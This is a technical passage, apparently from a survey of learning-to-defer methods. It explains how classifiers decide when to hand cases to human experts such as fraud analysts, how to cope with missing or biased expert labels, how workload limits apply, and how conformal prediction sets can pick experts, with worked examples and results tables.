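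The evidence from ordinary workplaces is mixed. At the bank, officers approved fewer requests around midday and after 17:00 than before 11:00. For a typical request, the chance of approval fell from about 36% to 32% at its lowest. Baer and Schnall estimate that keeping to early-morning approval rates all day would have brought in another $509,023 that month. But the estimate corresponds to only 32 additional repaid loans and assumes that approval made repayment more likely, when the officers may have been approving borrowers who were already more likely to repay. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* lists a study with a more direct measure of accuracy, in which financial analysts' forecasts got worse as they issued more of them in a day.

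Decisions can change over the day for reasons other than fatigue. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* examined nurses who assess patients by telephone. They gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 08:00 and 21.1% at around midnight, but the mix of calls also changes over the day. The study therefore compared calls that went roughly at random to more tired or less tired nurses, and found no evidence of decision fatigue. A company would have to check its own analysts for decision fatigue before building it into a deferral system.

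A merchant usually discovers fraud when the cardholder disputes the charge, which can only happen if the purchase went through. If an analyst rejects a purchase, the merchant doesn't find out whether it was legitimate, so an analyst who rejected everything would have no recorded errors. As a partial solution, Leitão and colleagues mention comparing analysts by how much they reject and how much fraud they let through. If two analysts receive similar purchases and each rejects 30%, the one who lets less fraud through is doing better.

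This problem doesn't affect every workplace. The bank could see whether borrowers repaid after it refused their requests, since the loans already existed. Borrowers repaid in 52.62% of approved cases and 38.71% of refused ones.

### The case that the data exist

Mozannar and Sontag assumed only that the system's builders can get samples of the expert's decisions, which they called a reasonable assumption. Organisations often keep such samples anyway. The bank's log showed which officer had decided each request, when and how, and the bank could match the decisions with repayments. The log contained about 880 decisions per full-time officer for one month, and nobody had to pay for extra labels.

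The officers in the log also differed widely in how readily they approved loans. After Baer and Schnall adjusted for each loan's recorded risk, the gap between several officers and a colleague at the same level was more than five times the largest effect of the time of day. This suggests that the choice of officer affects the decision more than the time of day does, though it doesn't show which officers are more accurate.

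Software settled 64,950 of the 95,041 requests without an officer, and the log has only one recorded decision for each of the others. One decision per case is enough for Mozannar and Sontag's loss if we treat the whole team as one expert, whose answer comes from whoever takes the case. The system can then learn which of the reviewed cases to give to the team, but not which member should get them. For the cases that software settled, someone would have to predict the missing answers, as the next section describes.

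### Estimating each analyst's accuracy from one answer per case

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeCCaF ("deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework"), a method designed for records in which only one analyst sees each case. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud, a second model estimates each analyst's chance of being right, and a solver distributes the cases.

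The second model trains on past alerts, using the case details x, the identity j of the analyst who reviewed each case, and whether that analyst was right. Its estimate is u(x, j), and its training loss is the deferral part of the one-vs-all loss, with the analyst's identity as an extra input. This loss includes only the analyst who reviewed the alert, so the other analysts' missing answers have no effect, unlike in the multi-expert softmax loss. For a new alert, the system runs the trained model once for each analyst.

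The shared model learns from about 26,000 answers, while a separate model for each of the nine analysts would learn from only that analyst's 2,900. The shared model can learn once that a certain type of application is hard for everybody, and use each analyst's answers mainly to learn how that person differs. But its estimate for an unusual analyst with few answers may be too close to the team's average. A new analyst has no answers yet, so the model has no basis for an individual estimate.

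### Pricing the two kinds of error

A merchant that lets a fraudulent purchase through loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. If it rejects a legitimate purchase, it risks losing the sale and the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues express both losses as multiples of the purchase price, so an error on a $1,000 purchase costs fifty times as much as the same error on a $20 one.

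The DeCCaF experiments use a simpler scheme, in which a missed fraud has a loss of 1 and a false alarm has a loss of λ. When training both models, Alves and colleagues multiply the loss on legitimate cases by λ. The classifier's output then approaches p / (p + λ(1 − p)) instead of p, where p is the probability of fraud. The classifier rejects an application when its output exceeds one half, which happens when p is above λ / (1 + λ). At λ = 0.057, it rejects any application with a probability of fraud above 5.4%.

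The weights also change what u(x, j) measures. Let s_j be analyst j's chance of catching a fraud like this one, and t_j the chance of clearing a legitimate case like it. With unlimited data, the estimate approaches

u(x, j) = (p · s_j + λ(1 − p) · t_j) / (p + λ(1 − p))

The denominator is the amount at stake in the case, meaning the expected cost of always deciding wrongly. The estimate is the share of that amount that the analyst would save.

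Suppose an alert has a 10% probability of fraud and λ is 0.057. On alerts like this one, Analyst A catches 90% of frauds and clears 60% of legitimate cases. Analyst B catches 60% of frauds and clears 95% of legitimate cases.

| | Chance of being right | Weighted estimate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 63.0% | 0.80 | 0.031 |
| Analyst B | 91.5% | 0.72 | 0.043 |

Analyst A is the better choice even though analyst B is right far more often. The weighting accounts for which errors each analyst makes, without a separate estimate of each error rate.

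### Why workload limits need comparable probabilities

When analysts have limited time, the system needs more than the order of the estimates within each alert, just as it does when deferrals to a single expert are capped. Sending one alert to the best analyst means another goes to someone else, so the system has to compare gains across alerts.

Suppose a senior analyst is right on 95% of easy alerts and 75% of hard ones, and a junior on 90% and 60%. Two alerts arrive, one easy and one hard, and each analyst has time for one. The senior is more accurate on both, so ranking the analysts on each alert doesn't determine who should take which. If the senior takes the hard alert and the junior takes the easy one, the expected number of correct decisions is 0.75 + 0.90 = 1.65. If they swap, it is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55.

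Leitão and colleagues likewise say that an analyst who is better than everyone else should get only the hardest cases, where the others are most likely to err. More precisely, the senior analyst should get the cases where their advantage over the others is largest. Their time would be wasted on a case so hard that even they could only guess.

The estimates therefore have to be on the same scale for every alert. Suppose the system estimates the senior's accuracy at 99% and the junior's at 80% on the easy alert, and at 72% and 63% on the hard one. It correctly ranks the senior higher on both, but it estimates the senior's lead at 19 points on the easy alert and 9 on the hard one. The true leads are 5 and 15, so the system gives the senior the easy alert when it should give them the hard one.

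DeCCaF assigns alerts in batches, such as one day's alerts. Its solver takes the estimates and the number of alerts each analyst can handle, and searches for the assignment with the highest total estimate. Every alert goes to exactly one analyst or to the classifier. Alves and colleagues saw no significant improvement from letting the solver run for more than a minute.

DeCCaF applies the limits only at this last step, so if an analyst is away, the system sets that person's limit to zero without retraining. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead builds the limits into training, for example by aiming to give a person between 55% and 65% of cases. Its decisions account for how much work the person has already done, whereas DeCCaF treats an analyst's first and last case of the day alike. DeCCaF also needs the whole batch at the start, but real alerts arrive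 through the day, so some may have to wait. It learns the analysts' abilities once, from past records, as do most methods with workload limits, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026).

With unequal costs, the estimates are again not comparable across alerts. Each is a share of the amount at stake in its own alert, and those amounts differ, but the solver in the published pseudo-code adds the weighted estimates without adjusting for this. At λ = 0.057, an alert with a 50% probability of fraud has 0.529 at stake, and one with a 2% probability has 0.076. If the senior's lead is 10 points on the first and 15 on the second, the solver would give the senior the second alert and save 0.011, when giving them the first would have saved 0.053. Multiplying each estimate by the amount at stake, which can be calculated from the classifier's output,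 could correct this.

### Results with simulated analysts

Alves and colleagues simulated the analysts because no large public record of real fraud analysts' decisions was available. The cases were bank account applications from a public collection of one million artificial records modelled on real ones. About 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the analysts and the classifier decided only those.

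The six test settings combined two alert thresholds with three values of λ. A missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a false alarm at the lowest value, 17.5 times as much at the middle one, and 3.5 times as much at the highest. Each setting had its own team of nine analysts. An analyst's chance of error depended on the application's details and the alert model's score. The researchers set the analysts' average costs close to the classifier's, with some better and some worse. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 predictions per analyst, and each alert had a prediction from one analyst.

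Alves and colleagues compared DeCCaF with four baselines. The three simplest were rejecting every alert, letting the classifier decide every alert, and distributing the alerts at random. The fourth, one-vs-all, used a separate model for each analyst and sent each alert to the analyst with the highest estimate or, if that analyst had no time left, to the next highest. In the random, one-vs-all and DeCCaF systems, the classifier and each analyst had to take about a tenth of the alerts.

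The table gives the cost per 100 alerts, counting each missed fraud as 1. The first column is the share of legitimate applications that the alert model was set to flag.

| Legitimate cases flagged | λ | Reject all | Classifier only | Random | One-vs-all | DeCCaF | Reduction from one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 6% |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 | 6% |
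| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 8% |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 15% |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 10% |
| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 7% |

The paper's abstract reports an average cost reduction of 8.4% but doesn't name the baseline. The last column averages slightly more, about 8.8%. In the second row, the cost per 100 alerts is 0.23 lower than with one-vs-all, which is equivalent to wrongly rejecting about four fewer applicants.

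Alves and colleagues ran 25 variations of each setting, and DeCCaF had significantly lower costs than one-vs-all in five of the six settings. In the first row, it was not clearly better than one-vs-all or random assignment. The significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence, because the 25 variations combine five random histories with five sets of workload limits and reuse the same team of analysts.

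DeCCaF models the analysts jointly and also plans the whole batch at once, while the one-vs-all baseline takes alerts one by one. Comparing the two therefore does not establish Alves and colleagues' conclusion that joint modelling is beneficial. The two methods were about equally good at ranking an analyst's correct answers above the wrong ones. At λ = 0.285, the one-vs-all estimates were better calibrated, yet DeCCaF still had 7% to 8% lower costs. Much of the gain may therefore come from the planning. Giving the one-vs-all estimates to the same solver would test this, but the paper does not report that experiment.

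At λ = 0.0114, both methods ranked the analysts' answers worse than chance. Alves and colleagues point out that even then, a system can lower costs by choosing well which alerts the classifier should decide.

The simulation also avoids some of the difficulties of a real fraud department. Every application has a true label, including those an analyst rejected, so the system can learn from false alarms a bank would never discover. The simulated analysts don't tire or improve, and their errors depend on information the system also has.

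### How past assignment can reverse a comparison

In the simulation, each past alert went to a randomly chosen analyst, so each analyst's record covers the same mix of cases, apart from chance. Some companies also assign alerts at random, but at the merchant Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, analysts escalate purchases they are unsure about, so senior staff get harder cases.

In the earlier example, suppose that three quarters of the senior analyst's past cases were hard, but only one sixth of the junior analyst's were.

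| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Share of hard cases | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 95% | 75% | 3/4 | 80% |
| Junior | 90% | 60% | 1/6 | 85% |

The senior is better on both kinds of case but has lower raw accuracy. A system that relied on the raw figures and had no workload limits would send every case to the junior. If half of the new cases were hard, the junior would be right on 75% of the new cases and the senior on 85%.

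DeCCaF estimates accuracy given x, so it can avoid this error if the details of a case show whether it is hard. The log records how often analyst j was right on the cases like x that went to j. This rate equals e_j(x) if, among cases with the same x, the choice of analyst was independent of who would get the case right. Random assignment guarantees this, as does any rule that uses only x.

Such a rule can still leave too few examples. If each analyst has 120 past cases, the junior has only 20 hard ones. The standard error of the junior's accuracy on hard cases is then about 11 points, and the junior has roughly a one in ten chance of looking better on them than the senior.

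Escalation causes a more serious problem, because the first analyst may have noticed something that the data do not record. Two purchases can look identical to the system even though the first analyst found one suspicious and passed it to a senior analyst. The senior analyst's record then contains the harder case, and collecting more data in the same way would not make the comparison between the two analysts fair. The senior analyst may also have had more time or phoned the customer, so some of their accuracy may come from those extra steps and would not carry over to an ordinary review.

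DeCCaF can send the hardest alerts to the strongest analyst, whose measured performance then falls. Alves and colleagues warn that this could be unfair, since employers routinely evaluate analysts on their results. They suggest regularly giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new training data if the analysts' behaviour changes.

In the second row of the cost table, random assignment costs 4.0 per 100 alerts and DeCCaF costs 3.40. As a rough estimate, assigning a tenth of the alerts at random and the rest with DeCCaF would raise the average cost from 3.40 to about 3.46, an increase of a little under 2%.

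## Filling in expert answers that were never collected

DeCCaF handles missing answers by training only on the analyst who reviewed each case. This is harder with losses that train a classifier and a rejector together, because they count a missing answer as a wrong one. If half the answers are missing at random, an expert who is right 95% of the time will appear to be right only 47.5% of the time. Dropping the unanswered examples avoids this error but also discards their true labels, which are useful for training the classifier.

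Researchers have instead predicted the missing answers before training, estimated them during training, or paid for a random sample of them. Prediction and estimation can go wrong if the unanswered cases differ from the answered ones. For example, a predictor trained on the records of the online merchant's analysts would have to predict their answers for purchases that the software approves by itself, which the analysts never review.

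### Predicting whether the expert was right

The softmax loss uses the expert's answers only to check whether they are right, so Mozannar and Sontag could fill in the missing ones with yes-or-no predictions of whether the expert would be right. They tested this on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty online workers' answers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They simulated an average worker as the expert by drawing one of the recorded answers for each image. This expert was right on 95.22% of all images, 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses.

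In each of ten trials, they kept half of the 10,000 images for testing and used the expert's answers to the other 5,000. They trained a network on those 5,000 to predict whether the expert would be wrong, and applied it to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which had true labels but no expert answers. They then trained with the softmax loss on all 55,000 images. For comparison, they trained a two-step system on the 50,000 images first, then used the 5,000 to teach it when to defer. For the confidence method, they trained the classifier on the 50,000 and the model of the expert on the 5,000.

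| Method | System accuracy | Share the model answered | Model's accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss, imputed labels | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% |
| Softmax loss, two steps | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% |
| Confidence method | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% |

The confidence method did slightly worse than the expert alone. The system with imputed labels beat the expert by about one percentage point while deferring only half the images to the expert. But the imputed labels account for little of its lead over the confidence method. The two-step system, which used no imputed labels, was only 0.26 points behind, and results varied by about that much between trials. The system with imputed labels also deferred more of the images than the confidence method, by 28 percentage points. If the decisions had stayed the same, counting each deferral as more than about 0.04 errors would have cancelled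 its advantage.

This experiment still used 5,000 expert labels. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, reduced the number to a few per class with a three-stage method:

1. Train a network on the true labels of all the examples, and keep the features it computes, a list of numbers that summarises each image.
2. Train a small predictor on those features to estimate whether the expert will be right.
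3. Apply the predictor to the unanswered examples. Where it predicts a right answer, fill in the true label. Where it predicts an error, fill in a wrong label at random.

The first stage needs no expert, and it makes the second much easier because images of the same kind already have similar features. The second stage also learns from images the expert hasn't answered. If the predictor is confident about a slightly altered copy of an image, training pushes it to give the same output for a heavily distorted copy. The third stage produces complete answers, so any deferral method can use them, including those that need the expert's actual label.

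Hemmer and colleagues first tried this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object grouped into 20 classes. They simulated one expert who knew 60 of the 100 kinds and another who knew 90. With six expert labels per class (120 in total), a system trained with the softmax loss reached 99.02% of the accuracy it had with all 40,000 expert labels for the weaker expert, and 98.81% for the stronger one. At ten seconds per label, 120 labels take 20 minutes and 40,000 take 111 hours.

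However, a system with 99% of the best system's accuracy can still lose much of the gain from deferral. In the two-group example, the best system is right 87.5% of the time and never deferring gives 80%, which is already 91% of the best. A system at 99% of the best would lose about an eighth of the gain. If deferral raised accuracy only from 90% to 92%, such a system would lose almost half.

The second test used a real radiologist's readings of 2,350 chest X-rays for one finding, a cloudy area in the lung. With six labels for each of the two possible answers, the softmax system reached 99.12% of its accuracy with full annotation, and two other deferral methods reached 98.83%. All three did better than the radiologist or the classifier alone.

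It is less clear whether twelve labels were enough to learn where this radiologist goes wrong. Hemmer and colleagues scored the predictor with F0.5, which combines precision and recall and gives precision more weight. One version scored 92.56%. If "right" is the outcome being detected, a predictor that called every answer right would score at least as well for any expert who is right at least 91% of the time. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025), a later paper that used the same radiologist's readings, puts this radiologist's accuracy at 99%. The CIFAR-100 results are more convincing. For the weaker expert, the predictor scored 84% with 120 labels, while calling every answer right would score roughly 65% to 75%.

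Most of the benefit seems to come from the first stage. With twelve labels on the X-rays, the same semi-supervised training scored 73% without the pretrained features, while a plain one-layer network on those features scored 89%. With 100 labels or more, the plain methods did as well as the elaborate ones.

Imputation could also make a system less fair if the predictor is worse for some patients. Hemmer and colleagues measured accuracy gaps between patient groups for three deferral methods, with and without imputed labels. With imputation, the gap between men and women shrank for two methods and grew slightly for the third. The gaps between age groups grew for all three, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points, which is evidence against their conclusion that imputation does not systematically amplify bias.

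### How wrong labels reverse a decision

Suppose that someone fills in the expert's record in the two-group example and, at random, flips 20% of the labels that record whether the expert was right. The expert is really right 95% of the time on group A. Of those correct answers, 80% keep their label, and 20% of the errors turn into apparent successes:

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

On group B, the same calculation turns 55% into 53%. The model is right 80% of the time on both groups, so a system trained on these labels never defers and loses the whole 7.5-point gain.

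Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help, because the average stays at 77%. The loss also appears suddenly. Flipping a share f of the labels lowers the expert's apparent accuracy on group A to 0.95 − 0.9f, which stays above 0.80 until f reaches one sixth. A system with 16% of its labels flipped would make perfect decisions given enough data, but one with 17% would never defer. If f is known, subtracting it from the apparent accuracy and dividing the result by 1 − 2f recovers the true accuracy, which here is (0.77 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.95.

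A predictor's mistakes are rarely random label flips, though. Hemmer and colleagues' method records the more likely outcome for each example, and this rounding introduces errors even when the predictor's estimate of e(x) is exact. The expert is more likely to be right than wrong in both groups, so every imputed label would be "right". A system trained on these labels would send everything to the expert and be right 75% of the time, five percentage points worse than never deferring.

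Keeping the probability avoids this. With the softmax loss, one can replace the indicator 1{m = y} on unanswered examples with the estimate ê(x):

loss = −log p_y − ê(x) · log p_⊥

The loss uses the indicator of whether the expert is right only as a multiplier, so replacing it with ê(x) gives the same average loss as real answers would, if ê(x) is accurate. Drawing each label at random, with probability ê(x) of "right", also gives the same average loss.

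Rounding does no harm when the expert is always right on some kinds of image and nearly always wrong on others, as the simulated CIFAR-100 experts roughly are. It may have affected Mozannar and Sontag's system, which also imputed yes-or-no labels. When the classifier is certain and the imputed label marks the expert as right, the softmax loss is lowest when deferral and the true class each get a probability of one half. This could explain why the system deferred nearly half the images.

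### Treating missing answers as hidden variables

When missing expert answers are predicted in a separate stage, errors in the predictions are not corrected later, because the deferral system is trained on them as if they were real answers. Nguyen and colleagues instead estimate the missing answers and train the deferral system together, using expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting a model when some data are hidden. It alternates between estimating the hidden values from the current model (the E step) and refitting the model to those estimates (the M step).

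The system has a classifier, a separate network to imitate each expert, and a rejector that gives the classifier and each expert a probability of being chosen. The model assumes that the true label comes from the answer of whichever one is chosen. The training data does not include which one should have been chosen for each example, or what the experts who did not answer would have said.

In simplified form, the E step scores each candidate by

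(rejector's current probability) × (probability that the candidate's answer is the true label)

and divides by the total. For example, suppose the rejector gives 0.5 to the classifier, 0.3 to the first expert and 0.2 to the second. The classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.6. The first expert's recorded answer is wrong, which counts as, say, 0.01, because a value of zero would make the logarithms infinite. The second expert did not answer, but the network that imitates this expert gives the true label a probability of 0.9. The three products are 0.30, 0.003 and 0.18, so the new probabilities are 62%, 1% and 37%.

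The E step also updates the estimate of the missing answer. It takes the imitating network's forecast and shifts it towards the true label, with a larger shift if the expert now looks like a good choice. With two possible answers and the numbers above, the probability that the second expert would have been right rises from 90% to about 98%. The two updates depend on each other, so the program repeats them ten times.

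In the M step, the rejector learns from the new probabilities of 62%, 1% and 37%. Each expert's network learns from that expert's real and estimated answers, and the classifier learns from the true labels. The program then returns to the E step with another batch of examples. After training, only the rejector and the classifier are needed.

This procedure lets the deferral system correct a poor early estimate of an expert, while imputing the missing answers in advance does not. However, the estimated answers lean towards the correct answer where the rejector already favours an expert, so the expert's network could overestimate the expert's accuracy on those cases. Real answers counteract this, but less so when there are few of them.

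Nguyen and colleagues removed some of each expert's answers at random and compared three ways of handling the gaps. The simplest lets the rejector choose only among candidates with a recorded answer. Another fills in the missing answers in advance, here with the semi-supervised method FixMatch, which Hemmer and colleagues also used. The table gives accuracy averaged over every possible division of work, from the classifier answering nothing to the classifier answering everything. The experts were two simulated ones for CIFAR-100, two pathologists for the colon images and eight human annotators for the mouse-bone images.

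| Data | Answers missing | Recorded answers only | Imputed in advance | Expectation-maximisation | No answers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 72.80 | 67.39 | 73.33 | 75.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70% | 67.68 | 66.52 | 71.19 | 75.38 |
| Colon | 30% | 87.48 | 86.86 | 90.50 | 89.49 |
| Colon | 70% | 87.09 | 86.92 | 88.41 | 89.49 |
| Mouse bone | 30% | 79.67 | 81.87 | 83.48 | 79.58 |
| Mouse bone | 70% | 81.31 | 82.55 | 83.10 | 79.58 |

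Expectation-maximisation did best in every row. With 70% of the answers missing, it scored about four points lower on CIFAR-100 and one point lower on the colon images than with full annotation. On the mouse-bone images, it did better with missing answers than the standard method did with all of them. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to annotators whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. With complete answers, the system favoured the annotator who did best on the training images, but that annotator was more than three points worse than the best one on the test images.

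Imputation in advance did worst on CIFAR-100, where each simulated expert made random errors half the time on ten of the 20 classes. Semi-supervised training assumes that an expert treats similar images alike, and these experts did not. The comparison may also be unfair to Hemmer and colleagues' method. Nguyen and colleagues' version of it, as they describe it, trains a separate network to copy each expert's labels, without the pretrained features that helped so much on the X-rays.

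Even with 70% of the expert answers missing, each expert had labelled about 15,000 CIFAR-100 images or 1,200 colon images, so we can't infer from these results how well expectation-maximisation would work with a hundred labels per expert. The true labels for the colon and mouse-bone images are majority votes of the annotators themselves, which makes the annotators look more accurate than they are.

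Training a network for every expert is also slow. With eight annotators, it took 12.8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 4.4 hours for the method that uses only recorded answers. Imputing the missing answers in advance took 27 to 30 hours. For larger teams, Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping similar experts or using one network that takes a description of the expert as an extra input.

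### Buying a random sample of answers

If the builders decide which expert answers to collect, they can avoid guessing the rest. They request each answer with a known probability ρ and weight it by 1/ρ if they collect it. Each answer's average weight is then 1, so the training loss is on average the same as if they had collected every answer.

Suppose we buy 10% of the expert's answers in group A and 40% in group B in the two-group example. The expert is right on 63% of the purchased answers, because most come from group B, where the expert is less accurate. Weighting group A's answers by 10 and group B's by 2.5 gives the correct average of 75%.

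*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses this weighting in a slightly different setting. Its system chooses an expert and can also buy extra information for that expert, such as encyclopedia passages to help check a claim. The team always has the true label and every expert's unaided answer, but may not know how the experts would answer with each source of information, because finding out requires buying the source.

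The probability of querying a source may depend on the input and on earlier records, but not on the current true label or on what the source would reveal. This condition does not hold when a fraud analyst escalates a purchase because of something the data do not record. Every source must also have some chance of being queried, because no weight can make up for a type of answer that is never collected.

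The weighted loss is correct on average but can be very noisy. If the team buys one source in four, each source it buys counts four times and each one it doesn't buy counts as zero. With an extended softmax loss, the estimated cost of using an expert then depends partly on how many sources the team happened to buy, even if the expert never errs.

Montreuil and colleagues reduce the noise by using one expert's unaided answers, which are always available, as a reference. For each combination of expert and source, the system estimates how often it errs when the reference expert is right and how often when the reference expert is wrong. In their example, the reference expert is wrong 20% of the time. Another expert with a certain source errs on 10% of the cases that the reference expert gets right and 60% of those the reference expert gets wrong. The overall error rate is

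0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 60% = 20%

Only the 10% and the 60% have to come from purchased data. Every record helps to estimate the reference expert's own error rate.

According to their formulas, if the team buys the source for a quarter of the records, the variance of the estimated error rate, multiplied by the number of records, is 0.52 with the reference method and 0.64 with a simple average over the purchased records. It is at least 2.56 with the extended softmax loss, which would therefore need about five times as many records to be as precise as the reference method. The reference method's advantage depends on how closely the two experts' errors are related. In a simulation where they were strongly related, it reduced the variance by 47.5% compared with the simple average. There was no comparable gain when the reference expert was uninformative.

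The team also compared buying all four sources for a few records with spreading the same number of purchases over more records. All the experts were software, with three language models for checking claims and three classifiers for detecting fraud. Spreading the purchases gave a lower average loss at all nine budgets for claim checking and at eight of nine for fraud. With 8,000 purchases in the fraud test, the loss including fees was 0.256 when the purchases were spread out and 0.263 when they were concentrated. Buying everything lowered the loss only to 0.252.

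These differences are small, and the team measured them on the same development data it used to choose the reference expert and other settings. The extended softmax loss did best at the two smallest budgets for claim checking, despite its noisier estimates. The weighting would work the same way for ordinary expert answers, though the paper doesn't test this. The reference would be a cheap expert who labels everything, and an expensive expert would label a sample.

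### Experts who were absent from training

All these methods train a system for particular experts, so a new expert would have to label examples and wait for the system to be retrained. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) avoids this by training on a population of experts. The deferral score depends on the case and on a context set, which is a short record of the expert's past answers. Each item in the set contains an input, its true label and the expert's answer. The rest of the loss is the same as Mozannar and Sontag's.

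The system is trained on many experts with different records and learns how a record relates to success on new cases. For example, it might learn that someone who has misread several speed-limit signs is likely to misread the next one. For a new expert, the system then needs only their record. In the paper's tests on traffic signs and skin lesions, this helped most when the experts differed widely. The paper leaves experts who change after training to later work.

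Training itself still requires many labels from every expert in the population. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, reduce that number by combining the population method with imputation. They use one network for all the experts, which predicts from an expert's record whether that expert would be right on a given image. They fill in all the missing answers with these predictions, then train the population method on the completed data.

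They simulated ten experts for each set of images. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, each expert was always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two. The traffic-sign experts knew 34 of 43 classes. For testing, the system received 50 past answers from each of ten experts, five of whom were not used in training. The table compares one version of the method with a system that treats all experts alike.

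| Data | Labels per expert | Classifier alone | Experts treated alike | Expert's record used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 90.4% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.3% | 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Traffic signs | 86 | 74.8% | 90.2% | 92.9% |

These accuracies were close to those of systems trained on every expert's real answers, which for CIFAR-10 meant about 45,000 labels per expert. On the traffic signs that the system deferred, the experts were right 95.0% of the time, the same as when the system was trained with full labels. However, the system achieved much of the improvement without knowing the individual expert. On CIFAR-10, deferral raised accuracy by 9.5 points even when the system treated all experts alike, and using the records added another 3.3 points.

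The records mattered more when the experts were weaker. With CIFAR-10 experts who knew only five classes, the system that treated all experts alike was 3.8 points worse than the classifier alone, and the system that used records was 4.4 points better. With experts who knew two classes, both systems did worse than the classifier, by 11.8 points without records and 0.9 points with them, so even the system with records still deferred too often to experts who were mostly wrong.

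Ramgolam and colleagues warn that errors in the small initial set of labels can do disproportionate harm, and that their method needs experts who are consistently right or consistently wrong on each type of input. By contrast, they say, Nguyen and colleagues' method handles inconsistent answers by using more data. The new experts in Ramgolam and colleagues' own tests were also not very different from the old ones, because any two people who each know eight of the same ten classes have at least six in common.

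*Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) goes further and needs no expert labels on the training images, whereas Ramgolam and colleagues' method uses about 100 per expert. Ramgolam and colleagues list *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* among the methods that adapt to a person through past decisions, so a new expert still has to supply some answers before the system can take their strengths into account.

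The number of answers needed depends on how much an expert's accuracy varies between classes. Fifty answers spread over ten classes give about five per class. For a simulated expert who is always right on some classes and always wrong on others, one answer per class would be enough. Real people are harder to tell apart. Someone with 95% accuracy on a class will get all five right 77% of the time, but someone with 85% accuracy will also do so 44% of the time. If the model has 90% accuracy on that class, the system should defer only to the first person, but five answers will often be too few to distinguish the two.

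## Choosing experts from a small table of past errors

A system that adapts to a new expert from fifty past answers still needs a deferral network trained on other experts. Bary and colleagues avoid this by taking an existing classifier, using conformal prediction to find the classes it cannot rule out, and choosing the expert with the best record on those classes from tables of past errors. Adding an expert to the team requires a new table but no retraining.

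### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a prediction set, a list of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the standard recipe:

1. Set aside n examples with true labels that the classifier has not seen in training. These are the calibration examples.
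2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to its true class. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, include every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.10, q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every class to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.20.

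The guarantee assumes that the new case is drawn from the same source as the calibration examples. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked together. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true class. Even a bad classifier gets 90% coverage, but its sets are too large to be of much use. Calibration uses only true labels, so it takes no expert time.

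The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for a particular group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of sets that achieve 90% coverage by always containing the true answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%.

The system answers a case itself when the set contains only one class, and its error rate on these cases can be higher than α. When a question has two possible answers, a set with both can't be wrong, so all the errors come from sets with one class or none. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calculates the error rate among one-class sets by subtracting the share of empty sets from α, then dividing by the share of one-class sets. If α is 5%, half the sets have one class, and none are empty, the system will be wrong on 10% of the cases it answers.

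### From the prediction set to an expert

If the set contains only one class, the system outputs that class. Otherwise it defers to the expert with the best past accuracy on the classes in the set. Bary and colleagues call this measure segregativity because it is meant to measure how well an expert tells the remaining classes apart.

Suppose two experts have each labelled 20 pictures of cats, 20 of dogs and 20 of horses. The table below shows invented counts of their answers.

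| True class | A: cat | A: dog | A: horse | B: cat | B: dog | B: horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 14 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 5 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 2 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 7 | 11 |

Expert A is better overall, with 49 right answers out of 60 against B's 46. For a new picture, the classifier gives 0.55 to cat, 0.38 to dog and 0.07 to horse. With the cut-off of 0.20, the prediction set is {cat, dog}. On past cats and dogs, A was right 29 times out of 40 (72.5%) and B 35 times (87.5%), so the picture goes to B. If the set had been {dog, horse}, the picture would have gone to A, who was right on 87.5% of past dogs and horses, compared with 70% for B.

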